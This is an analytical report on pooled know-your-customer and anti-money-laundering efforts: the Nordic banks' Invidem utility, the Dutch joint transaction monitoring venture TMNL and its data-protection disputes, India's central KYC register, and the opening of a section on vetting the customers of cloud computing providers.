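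| Banks the company uses | No common standard | Standard with every bank's questions | Standard with the 80 common questions, plus each bank's own 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| 6 | 600 | 200 | 200 |

With the long standard, a company with one bank answers twice as many questions as before, and a company with two banks gains nothing. The short standard never leaves the company worse off, but each bank then has to keep its own questionnaire and the staff and software to handle it. The utility was supposed to remove much of that cost. In practice, a long standard would be less of a burden than the table suggests, because official registers would answer many of the questions.

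Besides agreeing on the questions, the banks have to agree on what evidence to accept as an answer. All six want to know who owns the manufacturer. Suppose Danish practice requires a document naming the trust's beneficiaries, while Finnish practice accepts a register extract. Invidem would have to either collect the stricter evidence for everyone, which costs more, or keep separate national versions, which would undermine the standard.

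Bornstein told The Paypers that different national interpretations of the rules made it hard to develop an efficient standardised service. She also said that working across borders complicates agreements, and that some "interdependencies" between parts of the work are "not identified and understood until very late", all of which took time to resolve. She gave no examples of these interdependencies, but the banks' different renewal dates could be one, since they affect both when Invidem contacts a company and how each bank's systems handle the update.

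Bornstein told S&P Global in 2020 that agreement on one standard was a "unique advantage" over other utilities. In the later interview, she said that Invidem had still needed time to deal with the complexity. The dates support her account, because the standard already existed in 2020 but the service opened only in September 2021. Agreeing on the list of questions therefore cannot have been the last obstacle.

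Part of this work may become unnecessary once the EU's new regulation and AMLA's common data fields bind banks in Denmark, Finland and Sweden directly. Regulators will then impose some of what Invidem's owners had to negotiate privately and pay for. Norway is outside the EU and adopts such rules separately.

### What each bank still had to do

Invidem did not assess risk. "We are just presenting facts about a company," Bornstein told S&P Global. She attributed the limits on its data to competition law and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Competition law is relevant to judgements about customers because they can reveal a bank's business to its rivals. For example, Nordea would learn something about DNB's business if it knew that DNB had turned the manufacturer away, but not if it saw only the manufacturer's registration number.

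Bornstein also objected to shared ratings on principle. If someone analysed the data wrongly and gave a company "a stamp as a bad guy", she said, no bank would ever accept it. Banks that judge separately can make different mistakes, so a company that one bank rejects unfairly may find another that accepts it. This is a good reason for a utility not to issue ratings. It also applies, less strongly, to sharing facts, because a file that wrongly named a convicted fraudster as an owner could do a company similar damage.

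A bank that bought the manufacturer's file still had to load it into its own systems, judge whether Invidem's evidence was good enough, establish the purpose of the account, rate the risk and monitor the payments. The bank also remained liable for the result.

In the interview with The Paypers, Bornstein listed "ongoing monitoring" among the benefits to banks. Since Invidem held information about companies but not their payments, this presumably meant watching for changes such as a new director. She also promised shorter lead times and less exposure to money laundering but gave no figures for either. Better company information could shorten the early steps of a check. Its effect on money laundering would depend mostly on what the bank did next, and Bornstein described Invidem as "just part of the whole chain".

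### Customers and losses

There were few early reports on the service. Millde told Vixio in March 2022 that the system was working well, but Invidem declined to comment, citing commercial privacy. The following month Invidem signed the fund manager Indecap Fonder, its seventh client and the first that was not an owner, according to The Paypers' *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics* (2022). Until then, the six founders had been the only customers for about seven months.

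Indecap, Invidem's first outside client, managed around SEK 33 billion in nine funds and belonged mainly to Swedish savings banks. Savings banks also own shares in Swedbank, one of Invidem's founders, so the client was indirectly linked to the founding group. Bornstein had expected the agreement among six big banks to make other banks follow. Indecap was a modest start, and it probably needed files on far fewer companies than a bank does.

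Swedbank's *Annual and Sustainability Report 2022* and *Annual and Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) show what the venture cost one of its owners, in millions of Swedish kronor. The 2021 value was calculated backwards from the 2022 figures.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capital from Swedbank | 25 | 49 | 3 |
| Swedbank's share of Invidem's result | not stated | −31 | −29 |
| Value of Swedbank's stake at the end of the year | about 8 | 26 | 0 |

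By the end of 2022 the stake had cost Swedbank SEK 122 million. If the other five banks put in the same amount, as they had said they would, the six had invested about SEK 732 million, or €66 million at that year's closing exchange rate.

Invidem lost about SEK 186 million in 2022, judging by Swedbank's share of the result. It had around 40 employees when Bornstein spoke to The Paypers. Even assuming each cost SEK 1.2 million a year, staff would account for only SEK 48 million. Most of the money must have gone on other things, presumably software, data and contractors.

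The 2023 figure is harder to interpret. Swedbank started the year with a stake worth SEK 26 million, added 3 million and recorded a loss of 29 million, which reduced the stake to zero. The loss could be Swedbank's share of another year's trading losses, or it could include a write-off of whatever remained, so it can't simply be multiplied by six to get Invidem's loss for the year.

Invidem's service was worthwhile for a bank if the files saved it more than it paid in fees and capital. Invidem's losses alone don't show that the service was a bad purchase, because its owners were also its main customers. If they had paid higher fees, Invidem would have lost less money, but the banks would have been no better off overall.

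To break even on Invidem in 2022, Swedbank needed the files to save it SEK 31 million more than it paid in fees. Swedbank had 550,000 corporate customers, but many were in the Baltic countries or probably too small for the service. If Invidem had covered 5,000 of them, Swedbank would have needed to save SEK 6,200 (about €560) per company after fees. That seems achievable for companies with complicated ownership, provided the bank did not repeat most of the check. The reports of Invidem's launch and of its first outside client do not include the number of files, so it is hard to judge how close Swedbank came to breaking even.

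The fall in new capital from SEK 49 million to 3 million is better evidence of what Swedbank expected. The bank made a profit of SEK 34 billion in 2023 and could easily have gone on paying. It evidently did not treat every loss-making joint venture as worthless, because at the end of that year it still valued its one-sixth share of another Nordic joint venture, the payments platform P27, at SEK 120 million, even though its share of P27's loss was slightly larger.

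S&P Global had cited earlier cooperation between Nordic banks as a reason for optimism. Swish in Sweden, Vipps in Norway and MobilePay in Denmark are payment apps that almost everyone in those countries uses. Swedbank made a small profit on its share of the company behind Swish in both 2022 and 2023. These apps show that the banks can build a shared service, but they are a poor guide to demand for a KYC utility. A payment app becomes more useful to a customer whenever a friend joins, but a company gains nothing directly when another company joins Invidem.

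### Whether Invidem survived

Invidem still existed as a company on 31 December 2023, and Swedbank still held its stake in Invidem, valued at zero. The service may still have been running, since a company can go on trading after an owner writes off its stake. But if Invidem was still losing money at the 2022 rate, it would have needed new capital or much lower costs to continue through 2024. It is unclear whether it achieved either, or whether it still sells files.

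Swedbank did not explain the zero in its accounts, so any explanation of the losses has to rely partly on inference. The owners planned to launch Invidem in 2020 but did not do so until September 2021. It is fairly safe to infer that this delay added to the losses, because Invidem had to pay staff and suppliers before it had a service to sell.

Invidem had only one client besides its owners by April 2022. Slow sales to outsiders would help explain the losses, though it is unclear whether more clients signed up later.

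Bornstein named differing national rules as an obstacle, and Vixio described standardising the banks' data as costly and difficult, but neither directly blamed the losses on these problems. The product's limits are equally well documented, but nobody at Invidem is on record as saying that the owners found the files too limited. That is an inference from the amount of work each bank still had to do. There is even less evidence that liability was to blame, and Bornstein did not mention it in either interview.

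S&P Global reported in 2020 that McKinsey blamed most earlier failures on weak commitment from banks, overly ambitious designs and privacy concerns. Invidem addressed all three, since six banks had invested their own money, the service covered only facts about larger companies, and those companies controlled who saw their files. Invidem's losses suggest that a utility can avoid these problems and still struggle to cover its costs.

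Cheaper technology may be part of the reason, though this is also an inference. Encompass also sells its software to individual banks, so an owner could buy much of the same automation without agreeing on a standard with five competitors. That bank would still have to ask the manufacturer for anything missing from the registers, as would each of the manufacturer's other banks.

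## Dutch joint transaction monitoring and data-protection law

Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) pooled payment data rather than customer files from five Dutch banks. Invidem had kept facts about companies but left out their payments, partly because of EU data-protection law (the GDPR). TMNL faced the data-protection questions that Invidem had avoided, and the Dutch argued about them in public for years.

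The idea came out of round tables that DNB, the Dutch central bank, hosted in 2017 and 2018 (Ropes & Gray, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, 2020). ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank then gave themselves six months to find out whether joint monitoring was technically feasible and what legal problems it might raise (ABN AMRO, *Dutch banks join forces to fight money-laundering*, 2019). They founded the company in July 2020. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year (Computer Weekly, *Dutch banking’s transaction monitoring utility gets green light*).

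### What TMNL received and returned

Every bank has to monitor its customers' payments, but it sees only its own part of a chain of transactions. Suppose a manufacturer uses its account at Bank A to pay false invoices from a supplier with an account at Bank B. The supplier passes most of the money to a third company at Bank C, which lends it to one of the manufacturer's directors. Each bank sees a payment or two that could easily be ordinary business. Someone who could follow the money through all three banks would see that it had gone in a circle.

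TMNL was meant to find unusual patterns by linking data from several banks. AML Intelligence (2021) described a design in which the banks regularly sent TMNL pseudonymised customer data, with names and account numbers replaced by codes, and TMNL told the banks what it found. To link the data, the banks had to use the same code for the same account number. TMNL could then follow money between accounts without knowing whose it was, and a bank that received an alert could look up its own customer.

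The codes limit the damage if data leak, but the GDPR still applies to the database. Pseudonymised data are still personal data for anyone who can link the codes back to people, as the banks could. A payment pattern can also be distinctive enough to identify someone.

TMNL monitored only corporate clients until at least early 2024, according to Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*. When TMNL began, Ropes & Gray reported that the banks wanted wider coverage later.

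It is hard to tell how well this worked. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* mentions pilot findings on cocaine smuggling, so the method could evidently find cases worth investigating. But each bank reviewed its alerts alone and did not report the outcome to TMNL. This kept investigations confidential but prevented TMNL from learning which of its patterns led to real criminals. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, later asked how many of the alerts worth investigating had involved money laundering or terrorist financing, but there seems to be no public figure.

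### A bill to pool everyone's payments

TMNL started with a weak legal basis. Dutch law barred banks from outsourcing their transaction monitoring, and ACAMS noted that a planned bill would lift the ban and give the venture a firmer basis in data-protection law. The government submitted the bill, the Tweede Kamer's *Wet plan van aanpak witwassen* (2022), on 21 October 2022, more than two years after the banks founded the company.

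In Ministerie van Financiën's *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2024), the finance minister listed the bill's four measures. It would ban traders from accepting €3,000 or more in cash for goods, and let firms of the same type exchange data about higher-risk customers. It would also let banks monitor payments jointly as well as separately, and clarify when firms could use sensitive data, such as criminal records. Joint monitoring would cover all customers of the participating banks, including private individuals, but not individuals' payments under €100.

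The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had advised the government not to go ahead with an earlier draft unless it removed the authority's objection. The draft would have put every transaction of all Dutch bank account holders into one central database and let algorithms search it. The authority called this a banking dragnet that opened the door to unprecedented mass surveillance, according to Security Management's *Conceptwetsvoorstel aanpak witwassen komt neer op bancair sleepnet*. For a parliamentary round table in January 2023, the authority acknowledged good improvements in the revised bill but said its main objections still stood. One member reminded the Tweede Kamer in December 2022 that the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had also recommended dropping joint monitoring.

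Exempting small payments does little to meet this kind of objection, because rent, hospital bills and lawyers' fees are usually more than €100. Many donations are too, and the finance minister later confirmed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee* (2024) that a donation to a political party or a religious organisation contains data that the GDPR specially protects.

The chair of the Dutch Banking Association, quoted in Privacy-Web's *AP waarschuwt voor bancair sleepnet*, replied for the banks that payments that look normal at one bank may point to money laundering when combined with the same customer's payments elsewhere. The chair argued that joint monitoring was the only way to discover such patterns. The finance minister sided with the banks in a letter of 13 February 2023 to the Tweede Kamer.

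The association, known as the NVB, also published figures on how badly the existing system works. Dutch banks spent €1.4 billion a year on their anti-money-laundering duties and employed 13,000 people on them, one in five of their staff. Their systems produced millions of alerts each year, and 95 percent were false alarms. The banks reported about 263,000 unusual transactions in 2021, and the financial intelligence unit, the government office that receives such reports, declared about 47,000 of them (18 percent) suspicious.

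These are good arguments against the way banks monitor payments now, but weaker ones for pooling, because a joint system can also produce false alarms, and about many more people. TMNL could have shown whether its alerts were better than the banks' own if it had known the outcomes of those alerts. Without them, the authority's question of whether the intrusion was worth it went unanswered.

### How the venture ended

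On 6 September 2023 the Tweede Kamer declared the bill "controversial", which in Dutch practice leaves it to the next government. TMNL carried on and in November invited more banks to join, according to AML Intelligence's *Dutch financial crime coalition TMNL is opening up membership to more banks* (2023).

By then the EU was negotiating its new anti-money-laundering regulation. The European Commission's original proposal did not cover data sharing between firms. In a letter dated 13 February 2024, the Ministerie van Financiën told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany had proposed letting each country decide whether to allow joint facilities. The European Parliament refused because it wanted one rule for the whole EU. In the end only the Netherlands still insisted on a national choice. The outcome was a uniform rule that allows joint facilities in every member state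 but restricts the customers whose data they may share.

*Het Financieele Dagblad* reported on 25 February 2024 that TMNL did not comply with the new rules, as Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* recounts. Three days later a foundation asked DNB, the central bank whose round tables had produced the idea, to act against the five banks for outsourcing their monitoring unlawfully. In April the foundation complained in *In gebreke stelling en 3 WOO-verzoeken HRIF.EU aan DNB* (Human Rights in Finance.EU, 2024) that DNB did not seem to have started on the request.

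On 16 April 2024 the minister proposed removing everything from the bill except its limit on cash. He wrote that none of the four measures could remain in its existing form once the EU regulation applied, and that rewriting them all would take so long that the Netherlands might lose up to €600 million of European recovery money tied to the cash limit. In February a member of parliament had asked whether TMNL could continue if it shared only high-risk transactions. The minister replied, also on 16 April, that it could if it met every requirement of the regulation.

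In July 2024, the banks behind Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) announced that they would wind it down because its current model was incompatible with the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR), and that they would explore a model that could operate under the regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Paypers' headline described the change as an adaptation (Musat, 2024, *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR*). Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) counted TMNL among the initiatives that had failed.

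The regulation does not apply until July 2027, so in theory TMNL could have continued for three more years. The banks presumably saw little point in paying for a system that would then have to stop, especially after the government had dropped the bill meant to legalise it in the meantime. This is an inference, but it fits the dates better than the idea that the EU forced TMNL to close immediately.

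### Article 75 and its critics

Article 75 of Regulation 2024/1624, on partnerships for information sharing, replaced the Dutch plan. The finance ministry compared the article with the bill in an annex, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, which is the source for most of this table.

| | Dutch bill | Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Obliged entities of any kind in the EU, and public bodies |
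| Whose data they may share | All customers, except individuals' payments under €100 | Customers linked to higher risk, and customers about whom a firm needs more information to tell |
| What data | Payments, without reports of unusual ones | Customer information, owners, payments and reported suspicions |
| Check before the start | None, but independent audits later | The supervisor verifies the safeguards, if appropriate with the data-protection authority |
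| Official review | Within five years | Eight years after the regulation enters into force |

Both rules require logging and measures such as pseudonymisation, and both require a bank to make its own assessment before it acts on information it receives. Article 75 adds that the bank may not rely solely on the partnership's information. The members must assess the risks to people's privacy before they start, and the supervisor checks that they have. They need the financial intelligence unit's permission to share a reported suspicion, and they may not let algorithms work without human intervention. They may pass information to outsiders only in a few exceptional cases. Each country may add safeguards, as long as these don't make partnerships impossible.

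Article 75 allows banks to share more kinds of information than the Dutch bill, but about far fewer people. The limit on people mattered more for TMNL. In the false-invoice example, the manufacturer, the supplier and the third company all look ordinary to their own banks, and the circle appears only after someone combines their payments. If banks may pool data only about customers they already doubt, they will find the rest of a scheme once they have identified part of it, but they will rarely find a scheme that nobody suspected. The second category in the table helps a little, because a bank that is unsure about the supplier may ask, but it can hardly claim to be unsure about everyone.

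European data-protection authorities had wanted to stop partnerships altogether. In a March 2023 letter to the European Parliament, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB 2023), which brings together the national authorities, urged legislators to delete the sharing rules that member states' governments had added to the draft. It first objected that very large pools of customer data would result in "mass surveillance by private entities", whereas fighting crime is a public task. Banks normally report their suspicions only to the authorities, and the board regarded this restriction as a protection for the individual.

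The board's second complaint was that nobody had shown the sharing to be necessary. The Commission's impact assessment did not cover the sharing rules because the governments added them later. The board wanted a study of whether pooling works, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and how pooling affects the quality of suspicious transaction reports. It also thought the draft was too vague for people to foresee when a bank might share their data and lacked safeguards against blacklisting.

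The final text at least partly addresses the complaint about vagueness by requiring a prior check by the supervisor and limiting whose data may be included. The board has had no answer on necessity. TMNL was the obvious source of evidence, but it closed without publishing a success rate. When the Dutch government drafted its law to implement the EU package, the Dutch authority again insisted that such measures are justified only if they demonstrably work, according to Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet*.

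### What the GDPR asks of any shared utility

The GDPR protects people, not companies, but a company's file contains personal data. The manufacturer's file names its directors, Ms Keller and the family behind the trust, and includes copies of their passports. ABN AMRO's *Privacy Statement* covers the contact persons, directors, shareholders and beneficial owners of business customers for this reason. Payment records also contain personal data, since companies pay wages from their accounts. Restricting TMNL to corporate clients therefore reduced the personal data it handled but could not eliminate it.

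A utility first needs a legal basis for holding such data, and consent is hard to rely on. In most utilities the customer decides which banks may open its file, but the manufacturer cannot consent on Ms Keller's behalf. She would have to agree herself, and she could change her mind later. Her agreement must also be free, which is doubtful if the company will lose its bank account unless she agrees.

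A legal duty is a firmer basis than consent. Each bank must find out who owns the manufacturer, so it can record Ms Keller's name without anyone's consent. But its duty to check her doesn't require it to put her in a database that three competitors use. Unless a legislature creates that duty, the operator will probably have to rely on legitimate interest, which means weighing the benefit of sharing against the effect on her. If the data are a name and a shareholding that already appear in an official register, the benefit should usually outweigh the effect. A record of every payment she makes would be much harder to justify. A private company may keep records of criminal convictions, such as Mr Moreau's for fraud, only where a law authorises it.

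Under purpose limitation, an organisation may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. A second bank can safely use Ms Keller's passport copy for the same legal check, but not to offer her a mortgage. The rule is less clear for the manufacturer's payments. Its bank recorded them in order to make them and already has to analyse them for signs of crime, but sending them to a joint database goes beyond what that duty requires.

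Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may use only the data it needs, is awkward for any utility with a common standard, such as the more than 200 data points that Invidem's six owners agreed on. If a manufacturer has four banks and only one needs passport copies for everyone who owns more than 10 percent of the company, the other three shouldn't receive them. The operator can solve this by showing each bank only the fields it is entitled to, but it then has to maintain several versions of the customer's file instead of one.

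Under the GDPR, the controller is answerable to customers for the use of their data. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use it. An operator that only follows the banks' instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. An operator that designs the data standard or the detection models helps make those decisions, so it probably shares control with the banks. Joint controllers must agree who does what, but a customer can complain to any of them. The Dutch bill would have required the banks to record how they divided responsibility and liability.

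### How one wrong entry can close several banks

In its letter, the EDPB repeated FATF's warning that data sharing may encourage de-risking, in which banks drop customers to avoid a risk instead of managing it. Vixio's *‘A Disproportionate Negative Impact’* reports on another letter, in which the board warned that anti-money-laundering data can lead to companies as well as people being excluded.

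Sharing customer assessments can make an honest company far more likely to be refused by every bank. Suppose, hypothetically, that four banks each wrongly reject 2 percent of honest applicants, independently of one another. An honest company then has about a one in six million chance of being refused by all four. If the banks instead all act on one shared entry that is wrong equally often, the chance rises to one in 50.

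The true difference is smaller, because many banks buy the same commercial screening databases and so make some of the same mistakes. If each of the four banks reviews the entry itself and spots the mistake three times out of four, the share of honest companies that all four refuse falls from one in 50 to one in 12,800. This is the best argument for Article 75's rule that a bank must make its own assessment, even though the rule reduces the banks' savings. The rule protects people only if the review is a real one, and an employee with a long queue of alerts, most of them false, may find it safer to refuse the customer than to write down why another bank's warning was mistaken.

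People can correct an error more easily if they can see it. If a shared ownership chart still lists Ms Keller after she has sold her shares, she or the manufacturer can notice and have it corrected for every bank at once. But suspicions are kept secret, so a director whose payments matched a pattern by accident might notice only that one application after another fails.

### Which objections reach a register of documents

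The charge of mass surveillance applies almost entirely to pooled monitoring. A document register holds facts that a company knowingly supplies about itself and that change a few times a year. It does not record whom people pay, what they give to their church or when they see a doctor. The complaint that private firms are taking over police work is also weak against a register, since the law already requires banks to check owners' identities.

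The closure of TMNL is poor evidence that European data-protection law prevents banks from sharing KYC files. Swift, which is based in Belgium, has run its registry throughout the GDPR's existence, and Invidem opened under the same law.

Both designs face other objections. A register still needs a legal basis for including each director and owner. Article 75 will not provide one for a general register, because it covers customers who are linked to higher risk or whose risk is in doubt, and the manufacturer may be neither. The regulation also does not require banks to exchange KYC data to stop a rejected customer from trying the next bank. The Dutch minister thought it unlikely that a country could still add such a duty by itself, but he left open whether a partnership might achieve the same thing.

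Security is a greater worry for people named in a shared customer register than it was for those in TMNL's data. Software can look for patterns in payments using codes instead of names, but a bank checking who owns a company needs the real names. A register therefore has to store names with passport copies, and a thief could use both immediately.

The distinction also weakens if the operator adds Mr Moreau's conviction, a risk score or a note that another bank closed his account. The register can then shut people out in much the same way as a shared alert, and the case for requiring a specific law, a prior check by the supervisor and a separate decision by each bank is nearly as strong as it was for TMNL.

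## India's compulsory central KYC register

India has required banks to file customers' records with a central register since 2017, so the operator never had to persuade them to join. This duty also gives the register the kind of legal basis that a European document register lacks. The Indian register now holds more than a billion records, but firms still ask customers to resubmit the same documents because they distrust many of the files and India's financial regulators set different standards.

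### How a record enters and leaves the register

The government promised a central KYC depository in its 2012–13 budget, to stop banks and other firms from each collecting the same information, according to Manupatra's *Central KYC Records Registry nears operation* (2016). In November 2015 it gave the job to CERSAI, which also keeps India's register of property pledged against loans. The Central KYC Records Registry (CKYCRR) opened on 15 July 2016 under the country's anti-money-laundering rules.

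Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Master Directions*, its KYC rules for commercial banks, a bank has ten days to upload a new customer's record to the register. The duty covers individuals' accounts opened at commercial banks from 1 January 2017 and at other regulated firms from 1 April 2017. It also covers companies' accounts opened from 1 April 2021. Banks add older accounts at the customer's next periodic review, or sooner if the customer supplies new information.

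Each customer receives a 14-digit number, the KYC Identifier. A second bank asks the customer for this number or looks it up, and downloads the record with the customer's explicit consent. For individuals, consent has required a one-time password since May 2025, according to javajack's *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, an AI-generated index of CERSAI's notices. The register sends the password to the mobile number in the record and releases the record only after the bank enters the password.

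The second bank may not ask for the same documents again, with four exceptions. It may ask if the customer's details have changed, if the record is incomplete or below current standards, or if a document has expired. It may also ask if it considers more evidence necessary to verify identity or address, carry out enhanced checks or build a risk profile. This last exception is so broad that a bank that distrusts a record can usually find a reason to ask for more.

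If a customer moves house and tells one bank, that bank has seven days to update the register. CERSAI then notifies every firm that has dealt with the customer, and any of those firms that are banks must download the updated record. In most voluntary utilities, the customer has to keep the record current.

### More than a billion records, but little evidence of use

CERSAI's *Central KYC Records Registry* (2021) counted 5,047 registered firms and over 400 million records. Gupta's *Central KYC 2.0* (2026), using CERSAI's filings, reports about 1.03 billion records on individuals by the end of 2025. An April 2026 CERSAI notice, summarised by javajack, puts the total at about 1.12 billion. Some people have more than one record, so there are fewer customers than records.

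Invidem, by contrast, had seven clients seven months after it opened. Compulsion clearly solves the problem of getting firms to contribute.

CERSAI does not seem to publish a count of downloads, which would show how often firms use one another's files. The nearest substitute is the impression of one insurance executive, Girish Sehgal of ICICI Lombard, who told Financial Express that the existing register "saw about 25-30% usage" (*CKYC 2.0 trial begins; adoption holds the key*). He did not say whether he meant the share of firms that use it or the share of new customers whose records they download.

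Use has been low partly because the law required firms to file records long before it required them to use any. *PMLA Notification dated 19.7.2024* (Khandelwal and Dewal, 2024) explains that a rule change in July 2024 required firms to fetch a customer's record with the identifier wherever one exists. For the previous seven and a half years, a bank could apparently comply by uploading every new customer's record, without using any that other firms had filed.

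A bank has little reason to make a file useful if it files only because it has to. The Kenyan bank wants correspondent banks to accept the file it prepares for Swift's registry, whereas an Indian bank's upload mostly helps other firms win the same customer. In early 2025, KPMG's *Financial services POV Union Budget 2025-26* (2025) expected an overhaul to widen adoption, especially among "larger banks", which suggests that they were lagging. They may have had the least to gain because they open many people's first accounts and so supply files that other firms can use.

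Price is an unlikely explanation. When the register opened, an upload, download or update cost about ₹1, while a fresh paper check typically cost ₹20 to ₹35, according to Gupta. Counting only these fees, an insurer that always tries the register first, and pays for a ₹20 paper check when the record is unusable, saves money as long as more than one record in 20 is usable. This leaves out staff time and the cost of connecting the insurer's systems.

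### Why firms ask for the documents again

Many records are hard to use because institutions have uploaded them largely as PDFs and filled in different fields (Ikigai Law, *FinTales Edition 46*, 2026). Another firm's software can't read or compare them reliably. CKYCRR's notice on data hygiene (2025) lists fields that its software checks for junk values, including the mother's name, mobile number and email address. These checks can reject a phone number with a missing digit but can't detect a valid number that belongs to somebody else.

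Sometimes the firm can't find the record. According to javajack, CERSAI issued guidance in December 2025 after firms complained that a search had returned nothing, although the register confirmed a match when they later uploaded the same customer's details. By then the firm had collected all the documents again. The April 2026 notice tells firms to search by several details, such as mobile number, tax number and passport, before creating a new record for an existing customer.

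Errors also tend to stay in the register. Customers cannot view or correct their own records, Ikigai Law notes, and the firm that uploaded a record has little incentive to revisit it. The Reserve Bank gives firms seven days to report a change, but the securities regulator, SEBI, sets no fixed deadline. If a customer tells only a broker about a new address, the register may therefore still show the old one months later.

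Even perfect records would not end the repeated checks, because the banking, securities and insurance regulators each have their own KYC rules. A firm regulated by SEBI, the securities regulator, has no duty to treat a bank's check as sufficient. Invidem's owners had the same problem with differing rules across four countries, whereas these differences are within one country. Most records are for individuals, whose files contain little more than identity and address, so complex customers such as trusts and holding companies don't explain the disagreement.

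The securities market has its own registries, called KYC Registration Agencies. One of them, CDSL Ventures, passed 100 million records in January 2026, according to Angel One's *CDSL Ventures Crosses 10 Crore KYC Records Milestone* (2026). An investor can have a record in both systems.

Press reports differ on how far the Reserve Bank accepts the register's records. Business Today's *India planning single financial ID system to eliminate repetitive KYC checks*, citing Reuters, reported that regulators such as the Reserve Bank routinely reject them and require fresh paperwork. Free Press Journal's *Indian Banks, Insurers To Launch Unified Customer Identification System In August* reported only that the Reserve Bank does not accept them for all purposes. The second account is more credible, because the Reserve Bank's own directions order banks to use the register and let them ask for new documents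 when a record is inadequate.

### Who is responsible for a downloaded record

Until December 2025 India followed the usual rule on reliance, so a cautious bank had good reason to check a downloaded address again. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) then amended the rules to spare banks this second check. The firm that last uploaded or updated a record is now responsible for verifying the customer's identity and address. Unlike a safe harbour for a vendor's utility, the amendment leaves a supervised firm responsible for the original check.

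The protection is narrow for companies. Suppose the manufacturer is Indian, and Bank B downloads a record that Bank A uploaded. Bank A is responsible if it failed to verify the company's address. But if the record names Ms Keller as an owner instead of Mr Moreau, Bank B is probably still responsible for the mistake, because the amendment relieves B only of verifying the identity and address of the customer, which is the company. Tracing the company's owners is a separate part of the check.

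The protection also applies only if the record is current. If the manufacturer moved last month and nobody has updated the register, B may not be covered, even though the address was correct when A verified it. To rule this out, B would have to check that the company is still at that address, which is most of the work the amendment was meant to save.

The amendment may also discourage corrections. Suppose Bank C replaces an old phone number in the manufacturer's record and becomes the last firm to update it. The amendment assigns responsibility "as applicable", which may limit C's share to what it checked. If it doesn't, C is responsible for an address that A verified years ago. C might sensibly recheck the whole file before correcting anything, or put off the correction. Delay would breach the seven-day deadline, but a supervisor will rarely notice that a bank has failed to make a correction.

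### Consent and security

Consent practices were weak for years. javajack reports that in September 2023 CERSAI reminded firms to obtain explicit consent for downloads after finding that many account-opening forms lacked the necessary clause. In July 2025 CERSAI responded to complaints about unauthorised downloads and repeated updates, which it traced to technical faults at outside vendors. It told firms that they used vendors at their own risk and that a vendor's lapse would not excuse them.

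The one-time password makes it harder to download a file without the customer's knowledge, but it is sent to the mobile number in the record. That field is prone to junk values, and firms have changed it without asking customers. CERSAI's *CKYC circular on Modification of Customer Information (Mobile Number)* calls such a change "a grave breach of data integrity, customer privacy and regulatory compliance". If a bank replaces a customer's number with a sales agent's, the register will send the next password to the agent, who could then approve a download without the customer knowing.

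Customers will have to wait for stronger legal protection. India passed a data-protection law in 2023 but issued the rules under it only in November 2025, and enforcement will begin in May 2027, according to Gupta.

### The overhaul

Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced a revamped register, now known as CKYCRR 2.0, in her budget speech on 1 February 2025. The government has repeatedly missed the expected launch date.

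| When | Expected launch | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | During 2025 | Inc42's *Budget 2025* (2025) |
| Winter 2025–26 | End of February 2026 | Infinity Compliance's *CKYC Registry 2.0 to go live with DigiLocker integration by Feb-end* |
| May 2026 | July 2026 | Ikigai Law |
| Mid-2026 | August 2026 for banks and insurers, later for brokers and fund managers | Business Today |
| December 2026 | An "immediate priority", with no date | Mint's *One Nation One KYC* |

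In August 2026 CERSAI began moving firms to the new platform and held a week-long trial run. After a workshop on 2 December, the finance ministry still had not announced that the system was operating, and Mint advised customers to keep supplying documents.

The new version addresses many of the technical faults. Firms will send structured data instead of PDFs, and the software will check every field before accepting a record. It will also compare details with government databases, including those for tax numbers and Aadhaar, the national identity number. Face-matching will help find duplicates, and customers will be able to see who has opened their file. The government's contract for the rebuild is worth ₹1.61 billion, or about ₹1.40 per existing record.

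The billion existing records still need repair. Nishkam Ojha, a partner at Deloitte India, told Financial Express that institutions would have to clean up their old records and redesign how they take on customers. He expected faster account opening within 12 to 18 months, but thought lower compliance costs and wider reuse of files could take two to four years.

The confidence score planned for each record should help firms decide which records to recheck. It could also make firms more cautious. If a bank accepts a record with a middling score and the address turns out to be false, a supervisor may ask why the bank ignored the warning. The December 2025 amendment does not mention scores. Unless the Reserve Bank says what score is good enough, many banks will probably set a high threshold.

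Better software also leaves the regulators' separate standards in place. Ikigai Law proposes a common basic record that every regulator would accept, with extra requirements for riskier relationships in each sector. It warns that a single standard for everything could be reduced to the weakest requirements. Under its proposal, a bank customer who opens a brokerage account would supply only the extra information the broker needs. The finance ministry has so far concentrated on connecting the central register to the securities market's registries. That would make it easier for a broker to open a bank's file, but SEBI would still have to allow the broker to accept its contents.

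## Pooled vetting of cloud computing customers

Governments increasingly want compute providers, which rent out computing power, to check their customers much as banks do. Several providers may then have to vet the same customer. Banks' attempts to share this work are a useful guide to whether compute providers could share it too.

### Why governments want to know who rents computing power

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company that can't buy the chips may be able to rent time on them abroad. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was reportedly worth $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after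 finding this customer.

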